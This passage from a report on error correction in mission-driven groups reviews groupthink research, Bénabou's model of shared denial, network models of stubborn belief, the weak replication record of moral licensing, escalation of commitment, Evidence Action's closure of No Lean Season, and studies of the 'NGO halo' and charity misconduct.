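Finally, committed people may want both to keep the group stable now and to improve it over time. In two experiments, *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* found that people who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent than those who identified weakly when they were thinking abstractly, which tends to draw attention to long-term goals. A team leader who wants to hear the epidemiologist's doubts should therefore probably ask well before a funding deadline.

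## When a whole group shares the cause

Asking the epidemiologist for her doubts only helps if she has some. If everyone on the team believes in the drug, there may be no one with doubts to ask.

Groups often judge better than their members because individual mistakes cancel out. Suppose seven people on the malaria team vote on whether a warning sign is real, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. But if their hopes for the drug lead each of them to recognize an unwelcome warning only 40% of the time, the majority recognizes it only 29% of the time. Voting then makes the bias worse, even in a secret ballot. Members can also push one another toward the same mistake, and groupthink is the best-known theory of how this happens.

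### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory in 1972 by studying American foreign policy disasters, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group that had little contact with outsiders, no methodical way of making decisions and a leader who pushed a favorite plan. He later added stress, low self-esteem and similar ideologies among the members. He listed eight symptoms:

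1. an illusion of invulnerability
2. collective rationalization, or explaining away warnings together
3. belief in the inherent morality of the group
4. stereotyped views of outsiders
5. direct pressure on dissenters
6. self-censorship
7. an illusion of unanimity
8. self-appointed "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

Belief in the group's inherent morality is the symptom of groupthink closest to this report's subject. Members who assume they are good people doing good work may not ask whether a particular decision is right. This belief differs from moral conviction, which is about an issue rather than the group.

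Janis also thought that the pull toward agreement leads members to believe in their group's morality, and that this belief then contributes to bad decisions. His theory doesn't imply that groups formed around a good cause are especially prone to groupthink, so confirming it would not show that they are.

### How groupthink did in tests

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical case studies and 11 laboratory studies. Case studies that looked for the morality symptom got inconsistent results. Researchers found it among the trustees of Kent State University, who built a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the 1970 shootings, and among executives who illegally fixed prices in the electrical industry. The price-fixing case suggests that people can believe in their own morality without having a good cause.

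Janis considered the Watergate cover-up his best example of groupthink, yet he did not find the morality symptom there, while another psychologist, Bertram Raven, did. Researchers also disagreed about the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. One team found all eight symptoms, but Esser's own analysis, based mainly on the same official report, found five, and morality was not among them. Outsiders can't easily tell from documents whether people privately believed in their group's goodness, and these analysts also knew that the decisions had ended badly.

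More systematic work supported parts of the theory. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten decisions with an ideal type of groupthink and confirmed Janis's classification of his original cases. They found that groupthink was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to how close-knit the group was. Clark McCauley reanalyzed eight decisions and found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted a favorite plan, and similarity among members. He concluded that members had privately accepted the group's view in four of the six groupthink decisions and had merely gone along with it in the other two.

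None of the 11 laboratory studies changed how moral a group believed itself to be and then looked at its decisions. A few measured something similar. In one, groups whose leaders pushed their own solution felt more moral and discouraged dissent, but they also discussed more alternatives, contrary to the theory. The questionnaires were poor at isolating this belief. On one, 197 people's answers about morality clustered with their answers about unanimity and rationalization. On the other, answers to questions meant to measure the same symptom barely correlated.

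A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between how close-knit groups were and how well they decided. Close-knit groups may decide worse when they are large and bonded by mutual liking, but there was no sign of a similar effect when the bond was commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Groups may make worse decisions when failure would embarrass them. In one experiment, Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they performed poorly. These groups made worse decisions than groups that were not told this, unless they had an excuse for failing. Turner and Pratkanis see groupthink as an attempt to protect a shared positive image of the group. A team that thinks of itself as saving children has such an image to protect, though the experiment did not involve a moral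 cause.

Groupthink theory as a whole did poorly in empirical tests. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Studies rarely found the full set of effects, few experiments produced the bad decisions the theory predicts, and none supported the whole chain of causes. In *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. Janis did not rely on experiments, and a longtime critic writes in *The Psychologist* that Janis apparently found them rather sterile and artificial.

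Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory. The evidence is too weak to support the claim that groups that believe in their own goodness make bad decisions, because nobody seems to have tested that claim separately. A test would be fairly easy to design. In three of the experiments, researchers gave each member some facts that the others lacked and counted how many came up in discussion. Researchers could repeat this, tell half of the groups that their project would save lives, and see whether members of those groups kept more of the awkward facts to themselves.

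### How denial spreads without any pressure

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, who also co-wrote the model of taboos, shows how denial could spread even if nobody silences anyone. In his model, the members of a group work on a joint project that is in either a good state or a bad one. They all receive the same news about which it is. If the news is bad, each member can face it or deny it, which means forgetting it or explaining it away. Each then decides whether to keep working, at some personal cost, and later receives:

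value of the project × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Effort is 1 for someone who keeps working and 0 for someone who stops. The value is positive in the good state and may be negative in the bad one. The weight on a member's own work is α, so when α is low, her outcome depends mostly on her colleagues. While they wait for the result, members also feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. Without these feelings, nobody in the model would gain from denial.

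Suppose the project's value is 2 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, and that α is a quarter. Working lowers a person's utility by 0.2, and hope or dread is worth 0.3 times the expected result. Everyone is 80% sure the project is in the good state when bad news arrives.

If everyone else accepts the news and stops working, a member who does the same gets 0. If she denies it, she loses 0.2 by working, and her work does 0.5 of harm, a quarter of 2. She also gains 0.6 from hope, because she expects the full value of 2. Her total is −0.10, so she does better by accepting the news.

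Now suppose everyone else denies the news and keeps working. Their work will do 1.5 of harm whatever she does. If she faces the facts, she also feels 0.45 of dread while she waits, for a total of −1.95. If she denies the news, she loses 0.2 and the project does its full 2 of harm, but she enjoys 0.36 of hope, for a total of −1.84. Denial is now better for her, even though her hope is weaker this time. Someone who always remembers the news as good can't learn much from that memory, so she is still only 80% sure.

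She suffers the harm done by the others whether or not she faces the facts, so only the dread, which she feels if she faces them, affects this comparison. The others' denial therefore makes facing the facts 0.45 worse, while the weaker hope makes denial 0.24 worse. The difference of 0.21 turns a loss of 0.10 from denial into a gain of 0.11.

Finally, suppose that work in the bad state harms only the person who does it. She then has nothing to dread from her colleagues' denial. She gets 0 if she faces the facts and −0.25 if she denies them, so she faces them even if nobody else does. The other members are in the same position, so the denial dies out.

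| What the others do | Result if she faces the facts | Result if she denies them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the facts | 0 | −0.10 | Face the facts |
| Deny them, which harms her | −1.95 | −1.84 | Deny |
| Deny them, which does not harm her | 0 | −0.25 | Face the facts |

If a member benefits from the others' denial, the bad news is less bad for her, so she has less reason to deny it. This limits how far denial spreads in the group, though some members may still engage in it. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff keep making safe loans during a mild recession.

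In the harmful case, the same people with the same news could all face the facts or all deny them, and either pattern could be stable. This requires the harm that the others' denial does to each member (here 1.5) to exceed the chance of the bad state times the gap between the two values (here 0.2 × 4, or 0.8). The weight on hope and dread must also be between about 0.26 and 0.35 in this example. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it everyone denies them.

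Bénabou notes that altruism or a shared identity, like money, can make each person's welfare depend on what the others do. A good cause could therefore make denial more contagious. If the malaria team's drug is harming children, a technician who only wants his salary loses little when his colleagues carry on. A doctor who loves those children has much more to dread, and so more reason to believe the drug is fine. Someone who would never deceive herself if she worked alone may do so in such a group.

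The model also implies that denial tends to spread downward, because members are most affected by the denial of whoever can hurt them most, usually the boss. It suggests that groups are most at risk when their members have few ways out and their projects usually go well but could occasionally end in disaster, as with some new technologies.

Very bad news can break the denial. If the failing project did 3.5 units of harm instead of 2, a member would do slightly better by facing the facts even when everyone else denied them (−3.41 compared with −3.43). But when members' fates are more closely tied, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial.

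Denial leaves every member of this group with −1.84 after bad news, when they could all have had 0. It also spoils good news, because people who know they would have remembered bad news as good can never be sure the good news was real. Bénabou therefore argues that groups should protect dissenters before anyone knows what the news will be. Once members have committed themselves, a dissenter can only take away their hope, and they may all prefer not to listen.

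The example assumes that a member who faces the facts can't change what her colleagues do. In a real laboratory she could speak up. If speaking up had no downside for her and gave her even a 6% chance of stopping the others, facing the facts would again be better for her. So if a team habitually ignores warnings, its members may stop noticing problems as well as stop reporting them.

All of this is theory, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such denial across a whole firm or market. He cited indirect evidence from the American housing bubble. Managers in mortgage securitization were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and were slower to sell when prices fell. They seem to have sincerely believed in the market they were helping to inflate. But this doesn't show that they got the belief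 from one another, as the model requires.

### When stubbornness helps

Other models suggest that people who resist evidence can make a group more accurate. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes an influential model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In it, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know the new one is better. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she currently thinks is better and shares her results with her contacts.

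A run of bad luck can convince every doctor that the new drug is worse. They then stop prescribing it and never collect the data that would correct their mistake. If the doctors have fewer contacts, fewer of them hear about the bad results, and someone is more likely to keep trying the drug. Zollman found that less connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. Groups whose members start with more extreme beliefs could benefit in a similar way, because those beliefs are harder to shift.

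Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with a much wider range of parameter values. Having fewer contacts helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the options. On easier problems, it only slowed the group down. A team that could settle a question with one large trial would gain little from this kind of stubbornness.

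*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) adds confirmation bias to a similar model. One option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every member tries her preferred option 1,000 times and shares the results with everyone. She always accepts her own results, but the less likely a colleague's results seem to her, the more likely she is to ignore them. For example, if she thinks a colleague's result had a 10% chance, she accepts it 56% of the time with a mild bias and 32% with a stronger one.

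Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. Groups with more biased members agreed on the better option more often, because members who preferred it did not give it up after a few bad results. But these groups also took longer to agree. All of the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some of the most biased ones still disagreed after 30,000. If a malaria team took that long to agree, children might stay on the worse drug for years.

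Too much bias removed the benefit. When members completely rejected results they found too unlikely, some groups split permanently into camps that could no longer persuade each other. The bias therefore has to be mild enough that members sometimes accept contrary evidence.

Members also have to keep producing and sharing honest evidence. In the model, each researcher reports all her results and fully accepts those she collected herself. Real researchers who believe in a drug may discount their own unfavorable results or leave them out of a summary, and then their stubbornness no longer gives colleagues good data.

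The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that a group's research can become more reliable even when values push its individual scientists toward fixed conclusions. This is plausible when the scientists favor different conclusions. If everyone is stubborn about the same drug, nobody keeps testing the other one. Gabriel and O'Connor gave their simulated members random starting beliefs, so most groups began with some disagreement, but a group that forms around a shared mission may begin without any.

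### How like-minded people end up together

A group can lose its disagreements without anyone changing their mind. Bénabou cites an economic model in which managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it. He also notes that people who choose to join a group may come to believe in its prospects partly to justify joining. People who doubt the project are less likely to apply, and those who join may leave sooner, as Packer's model predicts for members who don't identify strongly with their group.

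Suppose half of the qualified scientists in a field believe the malaria drug will do more good than harm, and the other half doubt it. If the believers are four times as likely to join the project, 100 new members will include 80 believers and 20 doubters. Suppose 10% of the believers and 30% of the doubters then leave each year. After three years, about 58 believers and 7 doubters remain.

The chance that six scientists picked at random are all believers is less than 2% in the whole field but about 50% among those who remain on the project. The chance rises even though nobody has persuaded or silenced anyone and there is no new evidence about the drug. The rates are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary differences in who joins and who leaves can remove most of the disagreement that the network models rely on.

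The remaining members may then treat their agreement as evidence, but doubters who knew the drug just as well have left, and the group would look almost as united if the doubters had been right. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that her doubts are mistaken if everyone in the group who knows the drug well believes in it. Persuasion adds to the effect of selection, since someone alone in her doubts has no ally to help her hold on to them.

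The cause a group recruits for can affect how well it corrects its errors. An institute devoted to curing post-traumatic stress disorder could hire people who care deeply about patients but disagree about which treatment is best. Even if they were stubborn about different treatments, their shared cause would give them a reason to compare the results. MAPS set out to turn one drug, MDMA, into a medicine, so people who doubted that it could help had little reason to join. For the group, giving up on the treatment would mean giving up much of its purpose.

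A field can still benefit from groups like MAPS if other groups are equally attached to rival treatments and they all publish honest results. Each group keeps studying its own treatment long enough for others to judge it. But the field gets most of the benefit, and a group that backed the wrong treatment may be among the last to find out.

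## Moral licensing and the reluctance to stop a failing good project

Changing the work is the last of the five steps, and a group that accepts it was wrong may still carry on much as before. Psychologists have proposed two ways the wish to be a good person could hinder this change. Doing good may make people feel free to behave less well afterwards, or people may keep a failing project alive because ending it would feel like abandoning those it was meant to help. The first idea is better known, but it has held up poorly when researchers have repeated the experiments behind it.

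### Credits and credentials

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to behave less well after having behaved well, and psychologists explain it in two ways. In the first, good deeds earn moral credits, which work like money in a bank. A scientist on the malaria team who has worked three weekends in a row might feel she has earned the right to skip the tedious rerunning of spoiled samples, though she knows she ought to do it. In the second, good deeds provide moral credentials, which change how a later act looks. Her colleague also skips the reruns, but he reasons that someone as devoted as he is wouldn't neglect his work, so skipping them must be a sensible use of his time. He would be harder to correct because he doesn't think he has done anything wrong.

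The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first licensing experiments in 2001. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) summarizes their second study, in which participants who had the chance to choose a Black woman for an imaginary job were then more willing than other participants to prefer a white man for another job. Monin and Miller's explanation was that the first choice served as a credential. People who had just shown that they weren't prejudiced had less reason to worry that their next choice would look prejudiced.

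The effects were often large even though the samples were fairly small. In the data collected for *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015), Monin and Miller's first study has 140 participants and an effect size (d) of 0.26, and their second has 110 participants and a d of 0.71. Their third study provides two comparisons, with 21 and 19 participants, and d is about 0.9 in both.

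### Why the estimates shrank

Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons covering 7,397 participants and found an average moral licensing effect of d = 0.31. That would make licensing a real but fairly small effect. However, published studies averaged 0.43 and unpublished ones only 0.11. If the true effect was 0.31, the average study had a 28% chance of detecting it, so most of these studies should have failed to find it.

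Small studies inflate an average like this when journals prefer significant results. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference usually counts as significant only if d is above about 0.64. With 165 in each group, which is roughly what Blanken and colleagues recommended, the threshold is about 0.22. So if only significant results are published, every published small study will show a large effect, even if the true effect is zero.

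Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two statistical methods to try to correct for that bias. The first, PET-PEESE, fits a line relating the studies' effects to their standard errors and extends it to a standard error of zero, to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 0.3 report an average d of 0.50, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 report 0.15. A straight line through those two points gives an estimate just below zero. The second, a selection model, estimates how likely a nonsignificant study is to appear in the data and which true effect best explains the results.

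The first method gave a d of −0.05, which Kuper and Bott thought might be too low, and the second gave 0.18, which they thought might be too high. Even at 0.18, if we compared a random person who had just done something good with a random person who hadn't, the first would behave worse only about 55% of the time.

They also found plain mistakes in the earlier data. One meta-analysis listed an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3, and three results had the wrong sign in both existing datasets. Those three came from failed replications that Blanken and other colleagues had run themselves.

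In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken's team repeated a well-known study in which people wrote about themselves using words such as "caring" and then became less generous. The original study had only 14 to 17 people per group, while the replications had 105, 150 and 940 participants across all their groups. Some participants pledged money to charity, and some imagined running a factory and decided how often to switch on its costly pollution filters. People who had written flatteringly about themselves were no less generous or cooperative than those who had written about neutral things. When the team pooled the three replications with the original studies, the effect size was d = 0.07, with a margin of error that easily included zero. Around half of the participants had not followed the writing instructions, but excluding them did not produce a licensing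 effect.

Early estimates were also high because of which studies researchers counted. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point out that the first meta-analyses included only experiments, or parts of them, in which the researchers had predicted licensing. That left out many studies of moral consistency, in which people who do one good thing go on to do another. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds of study, covering 217 effects and 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad behavior, such as cheating, where the effect was about 0.25. People who first agreed to a small request for a good cause were more likely to agree to a bigger one.

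If this is right, the strength of the evidence for licensing depends on how a group ignores an error. Hiding the spoiled samples would be bad behavior of the sort these studies measured. Not getting around to rerunning them is closer to leaving a good deed undone, and the evidence of licensing is weaker there.

### Repeating the experiments

Corrections for bias rely on assumptions about which studies are missing, so new experiments are more convincing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second study as a registered report with 932 Americans online. When the choice was between people of different ethnicities, the licensing effect was close to zero (d between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom the researchers excluded). When it was between men and women, participants who had been able to show they weren't sexist were then less inclined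 to prefer a man, the opposite of what licensing predicts (d between −0.50 and −0.38). Attitudes to such questions have changed since 2001, which might explain some of the difference, but a general law of human behavior should still hold two decades later.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues took 25 findings from a random sample of the literature and repeated them online with about two and a half times as many participants. Of the original findings, 73% had shown licensing, but only 8% of the replications did, including one borderline result. Another 20% of the replications showed consistency, and 72% showed neither effect.

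The one large successful replication came from a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. It repeated some of Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 people and found the expected effect, but with a d of only 0.15.

### Does it matter who is watching?

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, offer an explanation for this mixed record. Licensing may depend on how people look to others, rather than on how they see themselves (as most psychologists had assumed). If so, it should appear only when somebody is watching. As experiments moved online, participants increasingly worked alone, so later studies would fail to find the effect even if the earlier ones were sound.

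A meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants coded how visible participants' actions were to others. The average licensing effect was 0.65 in observed studies and 0.13 in unobserved ones. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. The data were about nine times as probable if licensing occurs under observation as if it doesn't. They supported the absence of unobserved licensing by about the same ratio.

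This is the best case for licensing at present, but it relies on comparing separate experiments. Those in which participants faced an experimenter probably differed from the online ones in other ways, and the correction for publication bias may not have removed all of it. A good test would vary the audience within a single experiment. Monin and Miller did something like this in their third study, where some participants did both tasks for the same experimenter and others switched to a new one who had not seen their good deed. If reputation were the cause, the license should have been weaker with the new experimenter. The two effects were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.89, but this is very weak evidence against reputation as the cause because each comparison had only about 20 people.

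The meta-analysis also failed to support the credentials account's prediction that licensing is strongest when an act is ambiguous enough to allow a charitable interpretation. Licensing was no stronger for ambiguous acts than for clear ones.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing should rarely affect the early steps of error correction, since checking samples or reading a colleague's figures is mostly private. Changing the work is more public, because the head of the malaria laboratory has to tell her colleagues, and often her funders, whether the team will rerun its trial. If they already admire her, she may feel free not to rerun it. They may also accept that decision, because people judge someone with a good reputation less harshly.

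### Good companies and bad behavior

A few researchers have looked for licensing in organizations, where it would matter more. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer also supported a charitable cause. Those workers were about a fifth more likely to shirk. Because the experiment involved paid work, it is more persuasive than a questionnaire about imaginary job candidates. It also suggests that people can feel licensed by their employer's good deeds.

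Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American companies. Those that had done more for society later treated employees, customers and others worse, especially when the chief executive made a show of being moral. Ormiston and Wong interpreted this as moral licensing by leaders. But a company might also start a charitable program because it expects a scandal, and 49 companies are too few to rule out many explanations of this kind.

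More recently, Donnelly and colleagues replicated only a few licensing findings. In one, people who earned money through an online platform with a social purpose reported their income less honestly. Their situation closely resembles that of someone who works for a good cause, but this is one success among 25 attempts.

Several further assumptions are needed to conclude from this evidence that researchers who believe in their mission will ignore their mistakes. The first is that believing in a mission has the same effect as having just done a good deed. That may be wrong. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review by Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin, reports that people are more likely to stay consistent with their past moral behavior when they think abstractly about how it connects to their values, and mission-driven groups talk about their values a lot.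 But Blanken and colleagues found no difference between reminding people of their good traits and reminding them of their good actions, so the distinction between believing in a mission and doing a good deed is uncertain too.

One would also have to assume that an effect measured minutes after a good deed lasts for years, and that it extends from cheating and shirking to something as different as leaving an analysis uncorrected. List and Momeni's workers could feel good about their employer's charity while neglecting an unrelated job, but the malaria team's good deed is the job itself. A scientist who neglects her samples is failing the same children she feels good about helping, and she may well notice.

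None of the experiments described here measured whether people fixed mistakes in research. Moral licensing could contribute to the problem in groups with admired leaders and a trusting audience, but the evidence for it is too weak to add much support to the claim that conviction harms error correction.

### Projects that are hard to abandon

The second explanation, escalation of commitment, is closer to what research groups face. It means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. A team that has spent five years on a drug may fund a sixth year mainly so that the first five don't feel wasted.

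Schaumberg and Wiltermuth (2014), in *Desire for a positive moral self-regard exacerbates escalation of commitment*, found in three experiments that people more often continued a failing project when its main aim was to help people in need than when its main aim was to benefit the person in charge.

Schaumberg and Wiltermuth argue that people persist with failing projects meant to do good because they want to see themselves as moral. In one experiment, they measured the desire for a good moral self-image and checked whether it could statistically account for the difference in persistence between these projects and others. This evidence is only suggestive, because anything else that rises and falls with that desire could produce the same pattern. In another experiment, they tested whether the difference depended on conditions that should matter if the desire was the cause. Both tests supported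 their explanation.

A rival explanation is that people care more about those in need than about extra profit for themselves. If so, it can make sense to accept a smaller chance of success to help them. A 10% chance of curing a sick child may be worth another month's work when the same chance of a bonus isn't. The second test makes this less likely to be the full explanation, but a real research team would have both motives and might not be able to tell them apart.

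No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments, so the idea that a good cause increases escalation rests on one paper. The underlying escalation effect is also less solid than textbooks suggest. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment on personal responsibility, in which business students put more money into a struggling division if they had chosen it themselves.

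People also have a social reason to persist. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants in total, observers regarded someone who stuck with a failing course of action as more trustworthy. In one experiment, they entrusted such people with 29% more money. Their trust was partly justified, since people who had persisted later returned 15% more money than people who had given up. But a leader may lose some of her colleagues' trust by stopping a bad project at the right moment.

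Even a leader who interprets the evidence correctly can make the wrong decision for these reasons. Suppose another year of work on the malaria drug would use resources worth 1 unit, and the drug would do 5 units of good if it worked. The team should continue only if the chance of success is above 20%. Now suppose stopping would make the laboratory's head feel, and look, like someone who gives up on sick children, and avoiding this is worth 0.4 units to her. She will continue as long as the chance is above 12%. If a disappointing trial lowers her estimate from 40% to 15%, she will sincerely say that the trial changed her mind, but she will still continue the project.

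Licensing and escalation are not easy to reconcile here. If people persist because they want to feel moral, then those who already feel moral should find it easier to stop. A scientist who is already confident that she is good might be more able to say that the drug has failed. This would resemble the earlier finding that people who had first written about an important trait or value no longer disliked a moral rebel. So a good self-image could either help or hinder a group in stopping a failing project, depending on whether the group takes that image for granted or feels that it is at stake.

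### How Evidence Action stopped No Lean Season

Groups with a good cause do sometimes stop a failing project. The charity Evidence Action tries to turn promising development research into programs that reach millions of people. Its program No Lean Season gave interest-free loans to poor families in rural Bangladesh so that a family member could travel to find work in the hungry months between planting and harvest. The idea had worked on a small scale in high-quality studies, and at the end of 2017 the charity evaluator GiveWell named the program one of its nine top charities.

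Evidence Action tested the program again as it grew. According to Apolitical's *Scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints*, the staff mainly wanted to know whether more people were migrating and whether their families were earning or consuming more as a result. A large randomized trial of the 2017 program found no increase in migration. This result was hard to dismiss, because the loans could hardly help families through migration that would have happened anyway.

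GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that Evidence Action began discussing the preliminary results with GiveWell in July 2018. The two organizations agreed that the program should lose its top rating. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the program but continued it for another season and ran a second large trial.

Evidence Action closed the program in June 2019, before the results of that trial were ready. It had already cut ties with the local partner that ran the program, over allegations of forged permits and a requested bribe. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* says that the loss of the partner "tipped the balance". Finding a new one would have been expensive, and the 2017 trial had made the program look less worth the expense. Evidence Action's *The greatest hits of 2019* gives the same two reasons. Another funder's page,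 the Global Innovation Fund's *No Lean Season*, says that the fund had also suspended its money after learning of the allegations and of the deaths of people who may have traveled with the loans. GiveWell did not think the deaths contributed to the decision to close the program.

The bad trial result led Evidence Action to stop asking for donations to the program, which it closed only after a second setback. A devoted team could have responded to both setbacks by planning to find a better partner and try again, and that plan might have been right. GiveWell agreed with the closure. It thought the money would probably do more good elsewhere, though it did not consider the program "bad" or "ineffective".

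Evidence Action seems to have made this easier by saying in advance that it would keep testing its programs, and that if one had no impact, "then we'll shut it down", as Karen Levy of Evidence Action told WJCT (2019). Such a promise can offset the reluctance to stop. If breaking it would be as bad for the head of the malaria laboratory as looking like a quitter (0.4 units), the two cancel out and she returns to the correct threshold of 20%. If breaking it were worse for her, at 0.9 units, she would stop whenever the chance fell below 30%, and would give up on some projects worth continuing.

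Stopping also did little harm to the charity's reputation with GiveWell, the funder that mattered most. GiveWell had already praised the program in *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* for its "unusually strong self-analysis and transparency", and its overall view of the charity changed little after the closure. Stopping a program is consistent with a reputation for following the evidence, but an organization known for its devotion to a particular treatment looks as if it has lost faith when it stops.

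Evidence Action also had other work, so closing No Lean Season did not mean closing the organization. The program belonged to a part of Evidence Action that tested new programs, and everyone expected some of them to fail. GiveWell planned to move the leftover money it had directed to No Lean Season to the charity's deworming program, so donors could still feel that they were helping.

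## How mission-driven organizations handle their own failings

Evidence Action closed No Lean Season after the evidence turned against it, but one charity's good decision is weak evidence of how mission-driven organizations usually behave. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso had a less encouraging experience as a consultant advising the United Nations and various charities on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. In *The NGO Halo effect*, she recalls that they typically had rules and programs an auditor could check, but that these did not always prevent misconduct or help anyone detect it. She wondered whether staff thought good people in a good organization would behave well without such rules and programs.

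### The NGO halo effect

Most charities are nongovernmental organizations (NGOs). The NGO halo is the tendency of people inside an NGO to glorify its mission, values or staff. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs, 2024) proposes three ways this can lead to misconduct, and each would damage different steps of error correction.

With moral justification, people think their cause excuses what they do. The malaria team might mislead its donors by saying the drug reached 10,000 children when it reached 7,000, because it thinks the extra donations will save lives. The team may also fail to change its work if its leader ignores a complaint for fear that a scandal would hurt the cause.

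People who feel morally superior put their organization's values above the law or other people's norms. If a government inspector objects to how a malaria team stores its drugs, the team may dismiss her as a bureaucrat who has never watched a child die of malaria, and disregard her warning.

Moral naivety is the belief that everyone in the organization is good, so nobody needs to check on them. At one clinic, for example, nobody counts the drugs because the whole team thinks the nurse who runs it is a hero. Error correction then stops at the first step because nobody looks for problems. Even if someone catches the nurse selling drugs, her colleagues may just give her another chance.

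For *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 people who worked or volunteered for NGOs and collected 151 cases of misconduct of 17 types, including discrimination, abuse and financial mismanagement. Corrupt hiring, such as favoring friends or relatives, came up most often, in 47% of the interviews. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo: 45% to naivety, 25% to superiority and 22% to justification. Justification mostly led to false reporting, usually to donors, and also contributed to cover-ups. If these shares are right, misplaced trust in colleagues played a role in about twice as many cases as the belief that the cause excuses wrongdoing.

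The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. All of the cases involved misconduct, so they can't show whether people who glorify their organization behave worse than people who don't. The researchers themselves judged which cases fitted their theory, and they had no comparison group of ordinary companies, where managers also hire their friends and trust some employees too much.

Suppose someone classified misconduct at companies in the same way and 80% of cases fitted one of the three descriptions. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.15 (92 divided by 80), so fitting a description would barely distinguish NGO cases from company cases. If only 30% of the company cases fitted, the ratio would be about 3, and the halo would look distinctive to NGOs. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues accept that they can't conclude that the halo was the only or main cause of the misconduct.

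People can also find it hard to agree on what counts as misconduct. As an example of moral superiority, de Bruin Cardoso (2025) mentions Women on Waves, which offers abortions in countries where they are illegal. Some people would call this a serious wrong, and others admirable resistance to an unjust law.

De Bruin Cardoso next developed a questionnaire to measure the halo. In two studies with a total of 804 participants, a stronger halo was associated with more unethical behavior. In *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein linked unethical behavior to glorification of the mission, the values and the staff. These are correlations, although the title implies causation. Someone who has seen misconduct at a charity and stayed may play up the mission to justify staying. But naive employees are likely to notice less misconduct, which would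 make a real link look weaker than it is.

In a 2023 survey of 256 charity employees, respondents strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and that it was acceptable to achieve the mission by any means necessary, according to Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities' moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*. Many of them would probably make exceptions if asked about specific means, much as Baron and Leshner's participants did when they looked for counterexamples.

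### Misconduct in nonprofits and businesses

De Bruin Cardoso writes that organizations with a reputation for being good are "particularly prone" to bad behavior. If so, their employees should see more of it than other employees do. The best data on this are old. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Nonprofit Ethics Survey* (2008) reports on telephone interviews with 3,452 American employees in 2007, of whom 558 worked for nonprofits such as charities, religious organizations and schools. In the previous year, 55% of the nonprofit employees had seen misconduct, compared with 56% in business and 57% in government. These differences are within the margin of error of about four points.

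Nonprofits seemed better in 2003, when only 43% of their employees had seen misconduct. But interviewers asked about nine kinds of misconduct that year and 18 in 2007, so people had more chances to say yes in 2007. Some of the rise may still be real, because the average employee had also seen a larger share of the kinds asked about.

One difference does fit the idea of moral justification. In 2007, 8% of nonprofit employees had seen someone alter financial records, compared with 5% of business employees. The Ethics Resource Center calls this difference significant, but comparing two sectors on 18 kinds of misconduct should produce about one significant difference by chance.

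Of the nonprofit employees who had seen misconduct, 62% told management. The figure for business in the same year was 58%, according to the Standards for Excellence Institute's *National Ethics Survey Shows Decrease in Unethical Behavior on the Job*. Only about 300 people in the nonprofit sample had seen misconduct, so the difference could easily be chance. Nonprofit employees who reported misconduct were less likely to suffer retaliation than those in other sectors.

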